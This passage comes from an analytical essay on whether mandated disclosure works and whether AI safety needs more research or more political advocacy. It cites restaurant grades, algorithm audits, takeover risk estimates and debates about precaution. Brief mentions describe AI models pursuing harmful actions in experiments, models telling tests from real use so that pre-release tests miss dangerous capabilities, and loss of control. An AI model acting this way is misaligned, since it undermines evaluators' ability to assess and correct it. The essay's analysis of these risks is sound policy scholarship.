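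It is also hard to say what caused the reductions that did occur. The law applied to manufacturers across the country, so researchers had no obvious comparison group of similar factories without disclosure, and reliable figures from before the law were scarce. Federal regulators had wanted stricter rules on toxic chemicals for more than a decade but lacked good data until the Inventory supplied it. Stricter laws and regulations followed. Companies with national reputations may therefore have cut their pollution because they feared bad publicity, expected new rules, or both. I'd be wary of citing the Inventory as proof that an informed public can replace a regulator, because regulators seem to have made the most use of it.

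### Letter grades in restaurant windows

The restaurant grades should be an easier case, because hospitals count the harm. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles, which introduced grades in 1998, with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. They found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, restaurants with good grades earned more, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Scholars of disclosure have cited the fall in admissions ever since, and Fung and colleagues relied largely on it when they rated the grades "highly effective".

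The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in Los Angeles with the change elsewhere in the state. If monthly admissions fall from 100 to 75 in Los Angeles and from 100 to 95 elsewhere, the researcher attributes the extra drop of 20 to the grades. This is valid only if admissions in Los Angeles would otherwise have changed by the same amount as those elsewhere. If admissions also fell from 100 to 75 in a neighbouring county that changed nothing about its restaurants, the grades are probably not the explanation.

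In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data, added records of illnesses that doctors must report by law, and found that the 20% result did not hold up. They argue that hospital admissions in Southern California were unusually high before the grades came in because the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck there. In a summary of their working paper, they report that illnesses dropped sharply across the region in 1998. They also ran a placebo test, applying the same method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same "effect" there.

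They also point out that a handful of outbreaks account for the vast majority of admissions, so over a few years a single bad outbreak can look like the effect of a policy. Improved study designs avoid this error but cannot reliably detect even a substantial effect, so the data are consistent with the grades having prevented many illnesses or none.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the finding that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledge, though, that the fall is pronounced only in comparison with the centre and north of the state, and is statistically insignificant in comparison with the rest of Southern California. The grades may also have led restaurants in nearby counties to clean up, which would make those counties a poor comparison. But the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern, and we know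 there was an outbreak. The 20% figure should therefore not be treated as established.

The evidence for the middle of the action cycle is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco, where researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers' purchase intentions fell by 12% at restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. They fell by a further 9% when Yelp added an alert to the pages of the worst offenders. Restaurants with an alert then became less likely to receive a second one, apparently because they were responding to diners.

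However, a restaurant's score can improve without its kitchen getting cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, acknowledges some evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time. It also mentions Daniel Ho's findings of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. An inspector who knows that a B may cost the owner money might well overlook a few points to avoid an argument. Publishing grades can therefore make the inspections behind them less reliable.

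### Does mandated disclosure usually fail?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure fails. They can cite many examples, including several of the systems that Fung and colleagues reviewed.

Hospital report cards are a discouraging example. New York and Pennsylvania published them in the 1990s so that patients could avoid dangerous hospitals. Few patients knew about the cards or used them. People went on asking their friends and family, and hospitals with high death rates did not lose patients. Several researchers also found signs that surgeons whose results would be public became less willing to operate on the sickest patients. The effects were not all bad, since one study of heart surgery found more severely ill patients at better hospitals.

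At first glance, disclosing the hazards of workplace chemicals seems to have been just as ineffective. Since the 1980s, American employers have had to provide data sheets describing the hazards of each dangerous chemical on site. In one analysis, only 51% of the sheets were even partially accurate in every section. Workers could understand about 60% of what they read, and they seldom changed how they worked even when they understood it. Most could do little with the knowledge because they had few other jobs to go to and little say over their working conditions.

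But employers read the same sheets, and Congress's auditors reported in 1992 that 30% of those they surveyed had switched to safer chemicals in response to the information. Fear of lawsuits may have influenced some of them, and employers might exaggerate their good conduct in a survey. Still, a purchasing manager with some chemical training and a choice of suppliers is much better placed to use a data sheet than a worker mopping up solvent. Manufacturers and corporate buyers found the sheets so convenient that some began producing them for harmless chemicals too.

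The best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that disclosure fails when no one is in a position to use it. For example, most patients have not chosen a hospital before an emergency, and insurance and distance limit their options, so they can make little use of the hospital cards. Similarly, the law on plant closures gives workers 60 days' notice that they will lose their jobs, but it does not create other jobs, and the notice usually comes too late for a union to change the decision.

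This reply may explain too much. A policy's success can be explained by saying that someone was in a position to use the information, and its failure by saying that nobody was. The reply is useful only if we can identify, before publication, who the reader is and what that reader could do differently. The three conditions make this possible, at least roughly. Anyone could have used them to predict that a patient in an ambulance would not consult a table of death rates. They would have been less help with nutrition labels, which most shoppers ignore even though they are on every packet at the moment of purchase.

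Even if the reply is right, it weakens the usual justification for disclosure. Legislators usually justify disclosure by its benefits to ordinary people, but in these cases they mostly did not benefit directly. Their protection depended on an employer, an official or a union reading the document for them. All the documented cases in which disclosure and training about chemicals made a difference to workers came from unionized workplaces, and more than 90% of private workplaces in the United States had no union.

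### Readers who already have power

Mortgage lending disclosure is the clearest success among the eight systems, and its readers had a great deal of power. Since 1975 American banks have had to publish figures on their mortgage lending, which now show applicants' race, sex and income and the areas where they live. Few home buyers read them, but local campaigners used them to build public cases against particular banks. Bank regulators also read them, and under a separate law they consider a bank's lending record when it asks to merge with another bank, so the figures gave them evidence for a decision they already had the authority to make. Researchers noticed that banks tended to improve their lending to poorer communities just before applying to merge.

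People who audit algorithms often rely on a similar arrangement without saying who will take the regulator's role. In *Making Algorithms Public*, Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) examined four attempts to audit computer systems used in consequential decisions. They say the auditors in one case, an audit of facial analysis software called Gender Shades, assume that once the evidence is settled, "various mechanisms will hold companies accountable". They call transparency "a resource, not a guarantee of accountability", and their other cases show many ways it can go unused.

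COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to be charged with another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as comparable white defendants. The developer answered that this was the wrong measure of fairness, and computer scientists then wrote many papers about which measure was right. The power to stop using COMPAS lay with the courts. Several legal challenges failed because the program makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a judge, and it remained in widespread use.

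The buyer of ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to possible gunfire, did not share the critics' concern. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, used public records to review 21 months of alerts and found that 86% of the police responses ended with no report of any crime. The company said that police records were incomplete and that a shooting could have happened without a report. In an earlier study that the company had commissioned, police officers generally said the system was accurate and useful. Residents who worried about excessive policing could read the critics' report, but they were not party to the contract and could not cancel it.

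Pymetrics, which sells hiring tests in the form of games, opened its code to academic auditors after agreeing with them on the scope of the audit. The auditors did not examine whether playing the games well is related to doing a job well, or whether the tests disadvantaged specific subgroups such as Black women. The system passed, and the company advertised the result. The information reached employers who had the power to act on it, and it reassured them.

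Geiger and colleagues think these audits can succeed by helping the public question an institution, even if they settle nothing. The Pymetrics dispute, for instance, led the conference that had published the audit to introduce rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules may well help later, but they did not mitigate the risk, because the hiring software stayed the same. Geiger and colleagues also warn auditors against accepting an institution's existing standards uncritically. This warning complicates the hope of making disclosure work by directing it at powerful readers, because a court or police department that can act on a finding also decides which findings are relevant.

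### Documents that few people can interpret

Much of the writing about AI risk is harder to read than a restaurant grade, and even specialists struggle with some of it. Several governments keep algorithm registers, public lists of the automated systems their agencies use. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) describes Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of the Dutch register. She asked oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs, who should be the register's ideal readers, and they told her the information was of limited use. Only 5% of the entries included an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. She concluded that if the aim is accountability to outsiders, governments should write the register for expert intermediaries rather than the general public.

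A system card probably faces the same difficulty. A hospital administrator choosing between two AI models, for example, wants to know which one makes fewer mistakes with patients like hers, but each card reports results on tests its developer selected. If the developers chose different tests, she cannot use the cards to compare the models. If the hospital signed a three-year contract last spring, a new card will not affect her choice until the contract runs out. A score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge will mean little to her even if she reads it carefully. The card may be honest and thorough and still fail all three conditions for users.

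One response is to simplify the information. The US government, for example, turns road-test data into a star rating for rollover risk so that car buyers do not have to study it. But Fung and colleagues point out that a rating replaces the user's judgement about what matters with an expert's, so it depends on broad agreement about what to measure and on trust in whoever measures it. A county inspector grades restaurants, but when a developer both chooses the tests and writes the summary, a simple grade would mostly make the developer's view of its own product easier to absorb.

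An auditor's approval has a related weakness. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software that analyses DNA evidence, describes how people can interpret an audit as meeting the relevant standard even though it does not achieve what the standard's creators wanted. The standard then lends credibility to an inadequate audit. Someone who understands the technical details might notice the problem, but a buyer who doesn't knows only that the product was audited, and may trust a bad product more than if there had been no audit.

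Making every document readable for everyone may be the wrong aim. Environmental groups took the raw figures on toxic releases and let people look up factories by postcode. Ho argues in *Fudging the nudge* that detailed inspection data, unlike a letter grade in a restaurant window, allow intermediaries to check how well a food safety programme works and explain it to consumers. On this argument, a long technical document can be worth publishing even if hardly anyone reads it, as long as it contains enough detail for a specialist to check the claims.

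The specialists still need time, money and the right data. When ShotSpotter offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential look at its source code, the organisation declined because it lacked the resources, and because the code would not have answered the question without data on how the system performed. A charity or small regulator could reasonably make the same decision about a system card several hundred pages long. A few people who understood the card would be enough if some of them worked for an agency that could delay the product, but the agency would have to hire them before the card arrived.

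## The view that enough is known and further study delays action

Some critics of risk research argue that the people in charge already know enough to act on many dangers, and that more study mainly gives them a reason not to act. An agency with capable specialists can put off a decision by asking them for another study. The request sounds responsible, and the results may not arrive until after the next election.

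Whether enough is known depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard would cost a government $1 million a year and would prevent $20 million of harm a year if a suspected danger is real. The safeguard is worth its cost if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5%. If some experts put the chance at 20% and others at 60%, a study that showed which estimate was right would not change the decision. If their estimates ran from 1% to 20%, such a study could change it. The example ignores any harm the safeguard itself might do, which is a concern for people who would rather wait.

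Further research can be harmless even when it can't change the decision, since a chemist can keep measuring a pollutant while a campaigner lobbies against it. Research delays action if it uses money or people that would achieve more elsewhere, or if officials treat an unfinished study as an excuse to wait. Funders can fix the first problem by moving their money. Official excuses are harder to prevent, and they led three climate researchers to propose that scientists stop work.

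### The argument from political will

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, executive director of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a think tank in Paris, makes an unusually full case for this view as it applies to AI in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). CeSIA does the kind of work he wants funders to support, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He is mainly concerned with existential risks, dangers that could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless, such as losing control of an AI system more capable than people.

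He argues that useful safety measures already exist, but companies and governments don't apply them because few influential policymakers believe that the danger is real. He thinks few believe it because hardly anyone has talked to them about it seriously, since the field rewards research more than advocacy. He concludes that additional effort would do more good in advocacy than in research.

For the first step, Segerie cites SaferAI's ratings of how well AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, and a company that adopted the best practices found across all its competitors would score 59%. The 24-point difference supports his view, because at least one company already follows each of those practices. The remaining 41 points are harder to interpret, since no rated company had fully implemented the measures they represent. The ratings date from 2024.

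He describes the progress of a policymaker as a funnel:

- Level 0: the policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: the policymaker is convinced that the risk is real.
- Level 2: the policymaker actively pushes for safety.
- Level 3: the policymaker pushes for it even at some personal or political cost.

Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached even Level 0, though this is an impression from his own meetings. According to a tracker of public statements, 40 members of the US Congress, or about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026. Segerie counts roughly three members at Level 3. He accepted a reader's proposal for a longer scale that separates politicians who are privately worried from those who have said so on the record.

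The difficulty comes earlier in the funnel than this view usually assumes. Segerie thinks most policymakers never took in the message. If so, they aren't using research as an excuse for delay, and the complaint about further study applies to how the field spends its own time.

He also acknowledges that a conversation achieves little. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. He concludes that policymakers need to hear the message repeatedly from independent people. That is plausible, but the doorstep figure doesn't show that small effects add up, and a minister's adviser may respond quite differently from a voter.

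### Where the numbers come from

Segerie's ratio of 3.6 researchers to each advocate in US AI governance comes from a 2025 estimate by the director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had struggled to get funding. The director searched organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted staff mostly by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. He did not publish the list of names, so outsiders cannot easily check the sorting. Many researchers also brief officials, but he calculated that the ratio would still be nearly three to one if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional advocate.

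A ratio of three to one could be right for some fields. The director thinks it is wrong here because policy research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. With 56 advocates, an extra researcher would have to make each of them about 1.8% more effective to achieve as much as an extra advocate would. With 500 advocates, 0.2% would be enough. But this arithmetic applies only to research that works through advocates. Engineers at AI companies can adopt a published safety technique without an advocate's help, and the count left out technical safety researchers. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show that the field does too much technical safety research.

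Segerie's team also searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance. The results changed considerably when a reader checked them.

| How someone counted the submissions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact word: "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Search for biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| Exact word: "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| Exact word: "takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |
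| A language model looked for loss of control and similar concerns | 108 | 7% |
| Segerie looked for explicitly existential concerns, with a model's help | about 9 | 0.6% |

The reader had noticed that many organisations described the danger in other words. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, wrote about systems that developers could not reliably predict, audit or correct. Segerie replied that losing control of an AI system isn't the same as human extinction, and that explicit warnings of extinction or disempowerment were still below 1%. He added the correction to his post.

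His narrower claim holds, but it matters less than the original. An official who reads that developers may be unable to correct an AI system has learned of the concern, whether or not the writer mentions extinction. Segerie attributes the low count to self-censorship, and he has an example. Around ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, wrote a joint submission that named no specific risk because they feared officials would dismiss it. CeSIA declined to sign. But most of the 1,534 submissions probably came from people who care more about other problems.

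Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated the chance that AI systems will take over under two scenarios. "Plan D" is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people at each company try to implement safety measures. "Plan A" is a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, a relative reduction of 84%. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which makes the reduction 58%, and commented under Segerie's post that the benefit depends heavily on how well governments carry out the plan. These estimates are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

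The revision weakens the argument more than Segerie allows. At 19%, about two-fifths of the original risk would remain even if governments did nearly everything he hopes for. Part of the reduction would also come from giving technical researchers more time. If so, political will is valuable partly because it lets them finish their research.

### What readers objected to

Several readers doubted that existing best practices are good enough. One was thinking of AI systems that keep learning after release. A test before release might reveal very little about them, so a law requiring today's tests could leave people unprotected. Segerie answered that nobody will find out where the tests fail until companies have to run them and report incidents, and that companies won't volunteer data that might justify restricting them. This is a good answer, but it changes the claim from knowing enough to remove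 the danger to knowing enough to start collecting the missing evidence.

A professional policy advocate who had worked in corporate lobbying made a different objection, that companies study their audiences before they lobby and safety advocates who skip that step may repeat a message that doesn't work. He cited a Social Change Lab trial of about 3,500 people, which tested how reading about eleven harms from AI affected people's willingness to act. People raised job losses first without prompting, but reading about them did little to make anyone act. Extinction resonated least, and reading about AI-enabled warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. Segerie had asked for this sort of research and lists several other kinds he considers useful.

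One item on his list is particularly difficult to reconcile with the claim that research is no longer the constraint. In all his presentations to policymakers, he uses a paper on "agentic misalignment", about AI models pursuing harmful courses of action in experiments. He had believed that the field had enough demonstrations of this kind, but this one was so much better that he changed his mind. A funder who had accepted his earlier view might have refused to pay for the study he now finds most persuasive. Research that makes a risk tangible is already close to advocacy, and *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociological paper, examines how technical safety experiments do this for speculative risks about rogue AI.

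Events can persuade people too. Segerie concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking, may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all civil society organisations combined. But the officials he met drew a lesson only about cybersecurity, and some suspected marketing. He argues that a frightening event changes policy only if people already understand what it would mean. His meetings can't establish that in general, but they suggest that it is risky to wait for evidence to persuade people without explanation.

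### Why a field keeps producing papers

A field can publish too many papers even when its researchers put safety first. Segerie says that research carries more status than the work of changing policy, which is mostly invisible. Funders also see research as the safer choice, since a failed study wastes only effort, whereas bad advocacy can turn an issue partisan or lock in a flawed law.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain how such habits could sustain themselves. They describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their example, a student worried about AI joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads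 safety papers in her spare time. The people who recruited her also shape what she counts as useful work.

Segerie's complaint is close to what Ahmed and colleagues describe, although they don't make it themselves. A newcomer can show a future employer a forum post or a prize entry, but she has much less to show for six meetings with a ministerial adviser, especially if the adviser asked her to keep them private. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. The people who judge work in such an ecosystem probably enjoy reading research.

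However, Ahmed and colleagues disagree sharply with Segerie about how much influence this community has. They report that existential risk regularly appears in the news and that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to the community for solutions. They worry that its moral convictions are shaping policy without enough scrutiny. Segerie, however, meets officials who have never discussed the subject. Both could be right if a few well-placed advisers listen closely and most legislators do not. But the two accounts lead to opposite advice, because someone who thinks the community already has too much influence wouldn't want it to hire more lobbyists.

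Companies add incentives of their own. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview about this research, opens with an argument from Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that published the research. They contend that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish in mainstream venues. Under such limits, a researcher can more easily propose another test of a model than argue that a company should not sell it.

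### A proposal to stop climate research

Segerie wants research to continue, but in *The tragedy of climate change science*, Glavovic, Smith and White (2021) called for a moratorium on climate change research. They see an unwritten contract between science and society, in which scientists supply knowledge for the common good and governments use it. Glavovic, White and Smith (2022) wrote in *Scientists call for a moratorium on climate change research* that governments agree the science is settled but have not acted at the scale and pace required. They wanted the moratorium to last until governments took real action.

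Glavovic and colleagues considered more social science and traditional advocacy, but found no evidence that either would produce transformative change. They thought a moratorium was the least palatable option but the most likely to succeed.

It isn't clear why a strike by climate researchers would succeed. A strike works when the employer needs the work, and a government that ignored decades of findings might be glad to receive no more of them. A halt would also hurt people who use climate research for practical decisions. A coastal town that knows the seas are rising still needs research to decide how high to build its wall. Research continued anyway, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific assessment body, published major reports in 2022 and 2023.

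The climate researchers' pessimism about advocacy is a problem for Segerie too. He compares AI safety unfavourably with the climate movement, which had 3,907 non-governmental organisations admitted as observers to the UN climate talks by 2025, against some 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people in AI safety governance. Yet climate researchers still judged governments' response inadequate despite that movement. This suggests that AI safety could correct its ratio of researchers to advocates and still fall far short of getting an adequate response from governments. It doesn't show that advocacy is useless, since governments might have done even less without it.

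Climate scientists could also point to a consensus that governments accepted, whereas prominent AI researchers still dispute whether AI poses an existential risk at all. Ajeya Cotra suggests that AI's rapid progress could shift scientific opinion much faster than happened with tobacco or climate change. If she is right, researchers may come to agree more without a large research programme, though perhaps not before companies have made decisions that are hard to reverse.

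### From finding a gap to testing a remedy

Health researchers have had a similar argument about studies of disparities in health between social groups. In 2006 Amy Kilbourne and colleagues divided this research into three phases: detecting a disparity, understanding its causes, and reducing it.

Suppose a hospital finds that its poorer patients are less likely to have their high blood pressure under control. If two more hospitals find the same thing, the finding becomes somewhat more certain, but the patients are no better off. A trial that sends a pharmacist to half of those patients' homes could show whether visits narrow the gap. Studies that document the gap are easy to repeat because they may need only existing records, while a trial needs staff, money and the cooperation of whoever runs the clinic.

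Funders who think a danger is already well described can pay people to test remedies, an option that is overlooked when research is contrasted with political will. AI has many candidates to test, since Saeri and colleagues catalogued 831 proposed mitigations without evaluating whether any of them works. Even a legislator who was persuaded to act would need to know which of the 831 to require.

### The harms that few researchers study

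Large gaps in research on AI products that millions of people use would suggest that researchers do not yet know enough. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses.

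Corporate researchers increasingly focused on testing models before release and on alignment (training a model to behave as intended), and focused less on problems that arise once people use a product, such as bias. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities. Meanwhile, lawsuits against Character.AI alleged that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them.

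The percentages may overstate the neglect. A keyword search misses papers whose abstracts use other words, and a hospital's study of diagnostic software would be missing unless one of the eleven institutions took part. Other researchers have studied present harms for years. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers were mostly attempts to anticipate risks from AI's growing capabilities. Both groups wrote about inadequate governance, so researchers on each side have noticed that knowledge alone is not enough.

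Some knowledge is still missing. A psychologist who wants to know which features of a companion chatbot leave lonely teenagers worse off needs records of real conversations. The companies hold those records, and a larger grant wouldn't give her access to them. Strauss and colleagues recommend opening deployment data to outside researchers, and think companies would probably need some protection from liability before they agreed. Segerie is wrong to suggest that the field has the answers, but right about the obstacle, because in this case the research is missing partly because nobody has made the companies provide the data.

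The missing research does not justify every delay. A company can stop its chatbots from having romantic exchanges with children before anyone has measured the effect of each feature. The psychologist's study would matter more for harder decisions, such as whether a chatbot should remember an adult user's troubles from one week to the next.

### Risks with and without a known remedy

Whether further study delays action depends on whether anyone knows what action to take. For DNA synthesis, the action is fairly clear. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which can check the orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. Segerie says that no government requires these checks, although experts have recommended them for years. A law requiring them would affect every order, and another paper on how dangerous the organisms are would hardly change the case for checking. Researchers might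 still improve the screening software, but legislators can require checks before they do.

Digital sentience, the question of whether an AI system could have feelings, is at the other extreme. Even ministers who cared about it would not know what to do next. Segerie agrees that more research is the right response there. He objects to further study of risks that people already understand well enough, which he says "becomes a form of avoidance".

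Loss of control is harder to classify, and much of the disagreement is about it. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, once expected that preventing AI systems from acting against people would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks that about forty measures, none of which seem especially hard, would remove much of the problem, but he doubts that companies have the time or desire to adopt them. One reader recalled that he was talking about systems near human ability. Nobody claims to have a similar list for superintelligence, and Segerie accepts that nobody robustly knows how to align one.

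Some advocates would reply that a remedy exists even for superintelligence, because governments could forbid companies to build it. For them, political will is the main constraint. People who expect somebody to build it anyway need a technical remedy, which doesn't exist yet and which lobbying can't produce. Two people could agree on every fact about today's AI systems and still divide the same budget differently, depending on whether they think a ban could last.

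Other remedies could be put in place without new research or legislation. Constitutional classifiers are filters that block dangerous requests to an AI model and dangerous answers from it. Segerie complains that nobody has turned the method into software that any company can install, more than a year after its inventors published it. Safety teams at smaller companies, often a handful of people, have to build the filters themselves.

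## The view that acting before a risk is understood does harm

A safeguard can do harm if people adopt it before they understand the risk. It may block something useful, create a new hazard, or stay in force long after people have stopped believing in it. Those who worry about this want researchers to study a risk first and governments to intervene later. While the research is still under way, they would not consider it a failure that a well-documented risk has no mitigation.

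### Easy to change or easy to understand

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A government that followed the commission would have tarred the roads and done nothing about exhaust fumes.

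People who want early action cite the second half of this dilemma, and people who want to wait cite the first. Collingridge himself recommended choices that let a government discover its mistakes quickly and correct them at low cost. A city unsure about electric scooters, for example, could license 500 of them for a year and count the injuries before deciding. The case against early action is therefore much stronger when the action would be hard to undo.

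### The victims of precaution

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that those who demand safety in advance overlook the people whom precaution harms. He had argued this in an article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and he defended it after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) wrote that people learn by trying things and finding their mistakes, so they stop learning if nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. He thought the steam engine would never have survived such a rule.

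A country that gives up a cheap source of energy must pay more for another, and Wildavsky expected poor people to suffer most, in both health and income. Proving that a product will never cause harm is extremely expensive, because its maker must rule out one hypothetical danger after another. Small firms cannot afford this, so production moves to a few large organisations. If something unexpected then goes wrong, these organisations are all likely to respond in the same mistaken way, with less money left for recovery.

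Wildavsky concluded that safety rules should at least save more people than they kill, according to *Risks in the Modern World*, a text from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group. In a hypothetical example, one extra person dies for every $20 million a rule takes from household incomes, because families put off seeing a doctor. A rule that costs households $400 million and prevents ten deaths would then cause twenty. But if the figure were $80 million per death, the same rule would cause five deaths and save a net five lives. The test is therefore only as reliable as this estimate, which is very hard to make.

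Wildavsky called the alternative to prevention "resilience", the capacity to recover from harm after it occurs, but he did not want to rely on it entirely. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, which reviews his book *Searching for Safety*, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky preferred prevention when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If they lack either kind of knowledge, he expected prevention to do more harm than good.

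Short objects that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered. Societies became safer partly because governments paid people to monitor public health and look for hazards, and Wildavsky seems to favor less anticipation than that. Short also points out that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society but says little about who benefits and who is harmed. An industry may learn from an accident at a badly run chemical plant, for example, while the families living beside the plant bear the harm.

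Trial and error also depends on someone being able to try again. Engineers can study a burst boiler and build a better one, but a society destroyed by an error cannot correct it. Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His method also needs good documentation, because later engineers can learn only from the faults that earlier ones recorded.

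### Rules that fit the wrong future

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, makes a similar argument about AI. He spent five months in the White House in 2025 as the main writer of the government's AI Action Plan. He is cautious about regulation even though he expects AI to become very powerful. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later in 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80% or more.

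Ball's main concern is that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules limit what a government can do later. He accepts small steps now, but he thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology or its economics to take ambitious ones, and that a mistaken rule could help bring about the outcome its supporters fear. For example, a law against publishing powerful models openly might prevent some misuse, but it might also leave a few companies with enormous power. Ball entered the field to defend open models for this reason, though he accepts that they could turn out to be a terrible idea.

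He also expects rules based on computing power to become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers. A rule that counted only initial training would not account for those improvements.

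Another of his examples is an AI system that learns new skills on the job. If developers do this by giving the system a very long memory for each task, he thinks regulators could treat it much like today's systems. If the system permanently changes itself as it learns, the risks are quite different. He does not want a law that assumes either version.

Even a well-designed agency could drift from its purpose. SB 1047 originally proposed a body to oversee the companies building the most advanced models. Ball feared that teachers, actors and therapists whose jobs were under threat would press such a body to protect them, leaving it less time for catastrophic risks.

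Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would avoid the problem with training thresholds, but it also depends on a guess about the future, and would work badly if small companies learned to build equally dangerous systems.

Ball does support early action against some threats. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe a powerful enough quantum computer could break today's encryption. They also know what kind of encryption would resist it, so the American government has set standards and phone makers have begun to use them. This case fits Wildavsky's conditions for prevention, because people can predict the danger and know the remedy. Ball would also strengthen defences against biological and cyber attacks, although he finds those problems less well defined.

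The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that governments may be too late if they wait until they see the danger clearly. If they pass a rule early, they can find its faults and revise it while less is at stake. This is close to Wildavsky's own argument, applied to legislators instead of engineers. It works only if legislators revise their rules, and Wiblin conceded that they often don't. Putting an expiry date on a rule would force them to reconsider it.

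### What a study is worth

Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma" is a version of Collingridge's problem in which the technology, AI, improves unusually fast, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Their report recommends neither acting early nor waiting. It notes that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities. Another year of testing may therefore be less conclusive than people who want to wait hope.

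Whether to wait also depends on what a government would do with what it learned. In an example with invented numbers, a government thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a risk is real, in which case it would lose 100. It can remove the risk now by spending 15. The expected loss from ignoring the risk is 0.2 × 100, or 20, so acting now is better than ignoring it.

It could also pay 1 for a study that will settle the question. If the risk is real, 10 of the 100 in harm becomes unavoidable while the researchers work, and the government can still prevent the other 90 for 15 when they finish. Let *q* be the chance that the government acts if the researchers find that the risk is real. The expected cost of studying first is:

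1 + 0.2 × [10 + 15*q* + 90(1 − *q*)] = 21 − 15*q*

| What the government does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignores the risk | 20 |
| Acts now | 15 |
| Studies first and is certain to act on a bad result (*q* = 1) | 6 |
| Studies first, with an even chance of acting on it (*q* = 0.5) | 13.5 |
| Studies first, with a 40% chance of acting on it (*q* = 0.4) | 15 |
| Studies first and never acts on it (*q* = 0) | 21 |

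A government that uses its research should study first, because there is a 0.8 chance that the study will save it from spending 15 unnecessarily. But if *q* is below 0.4, acting now is cheaper. If *q* is zero, the study is worse than ignoring the risk, because the government pays for the research and still suffers the harm. Two people could agree on all the science and still disagree about waiting, if one trusts the government to use the study and the other has seen it ignore earlier ones.

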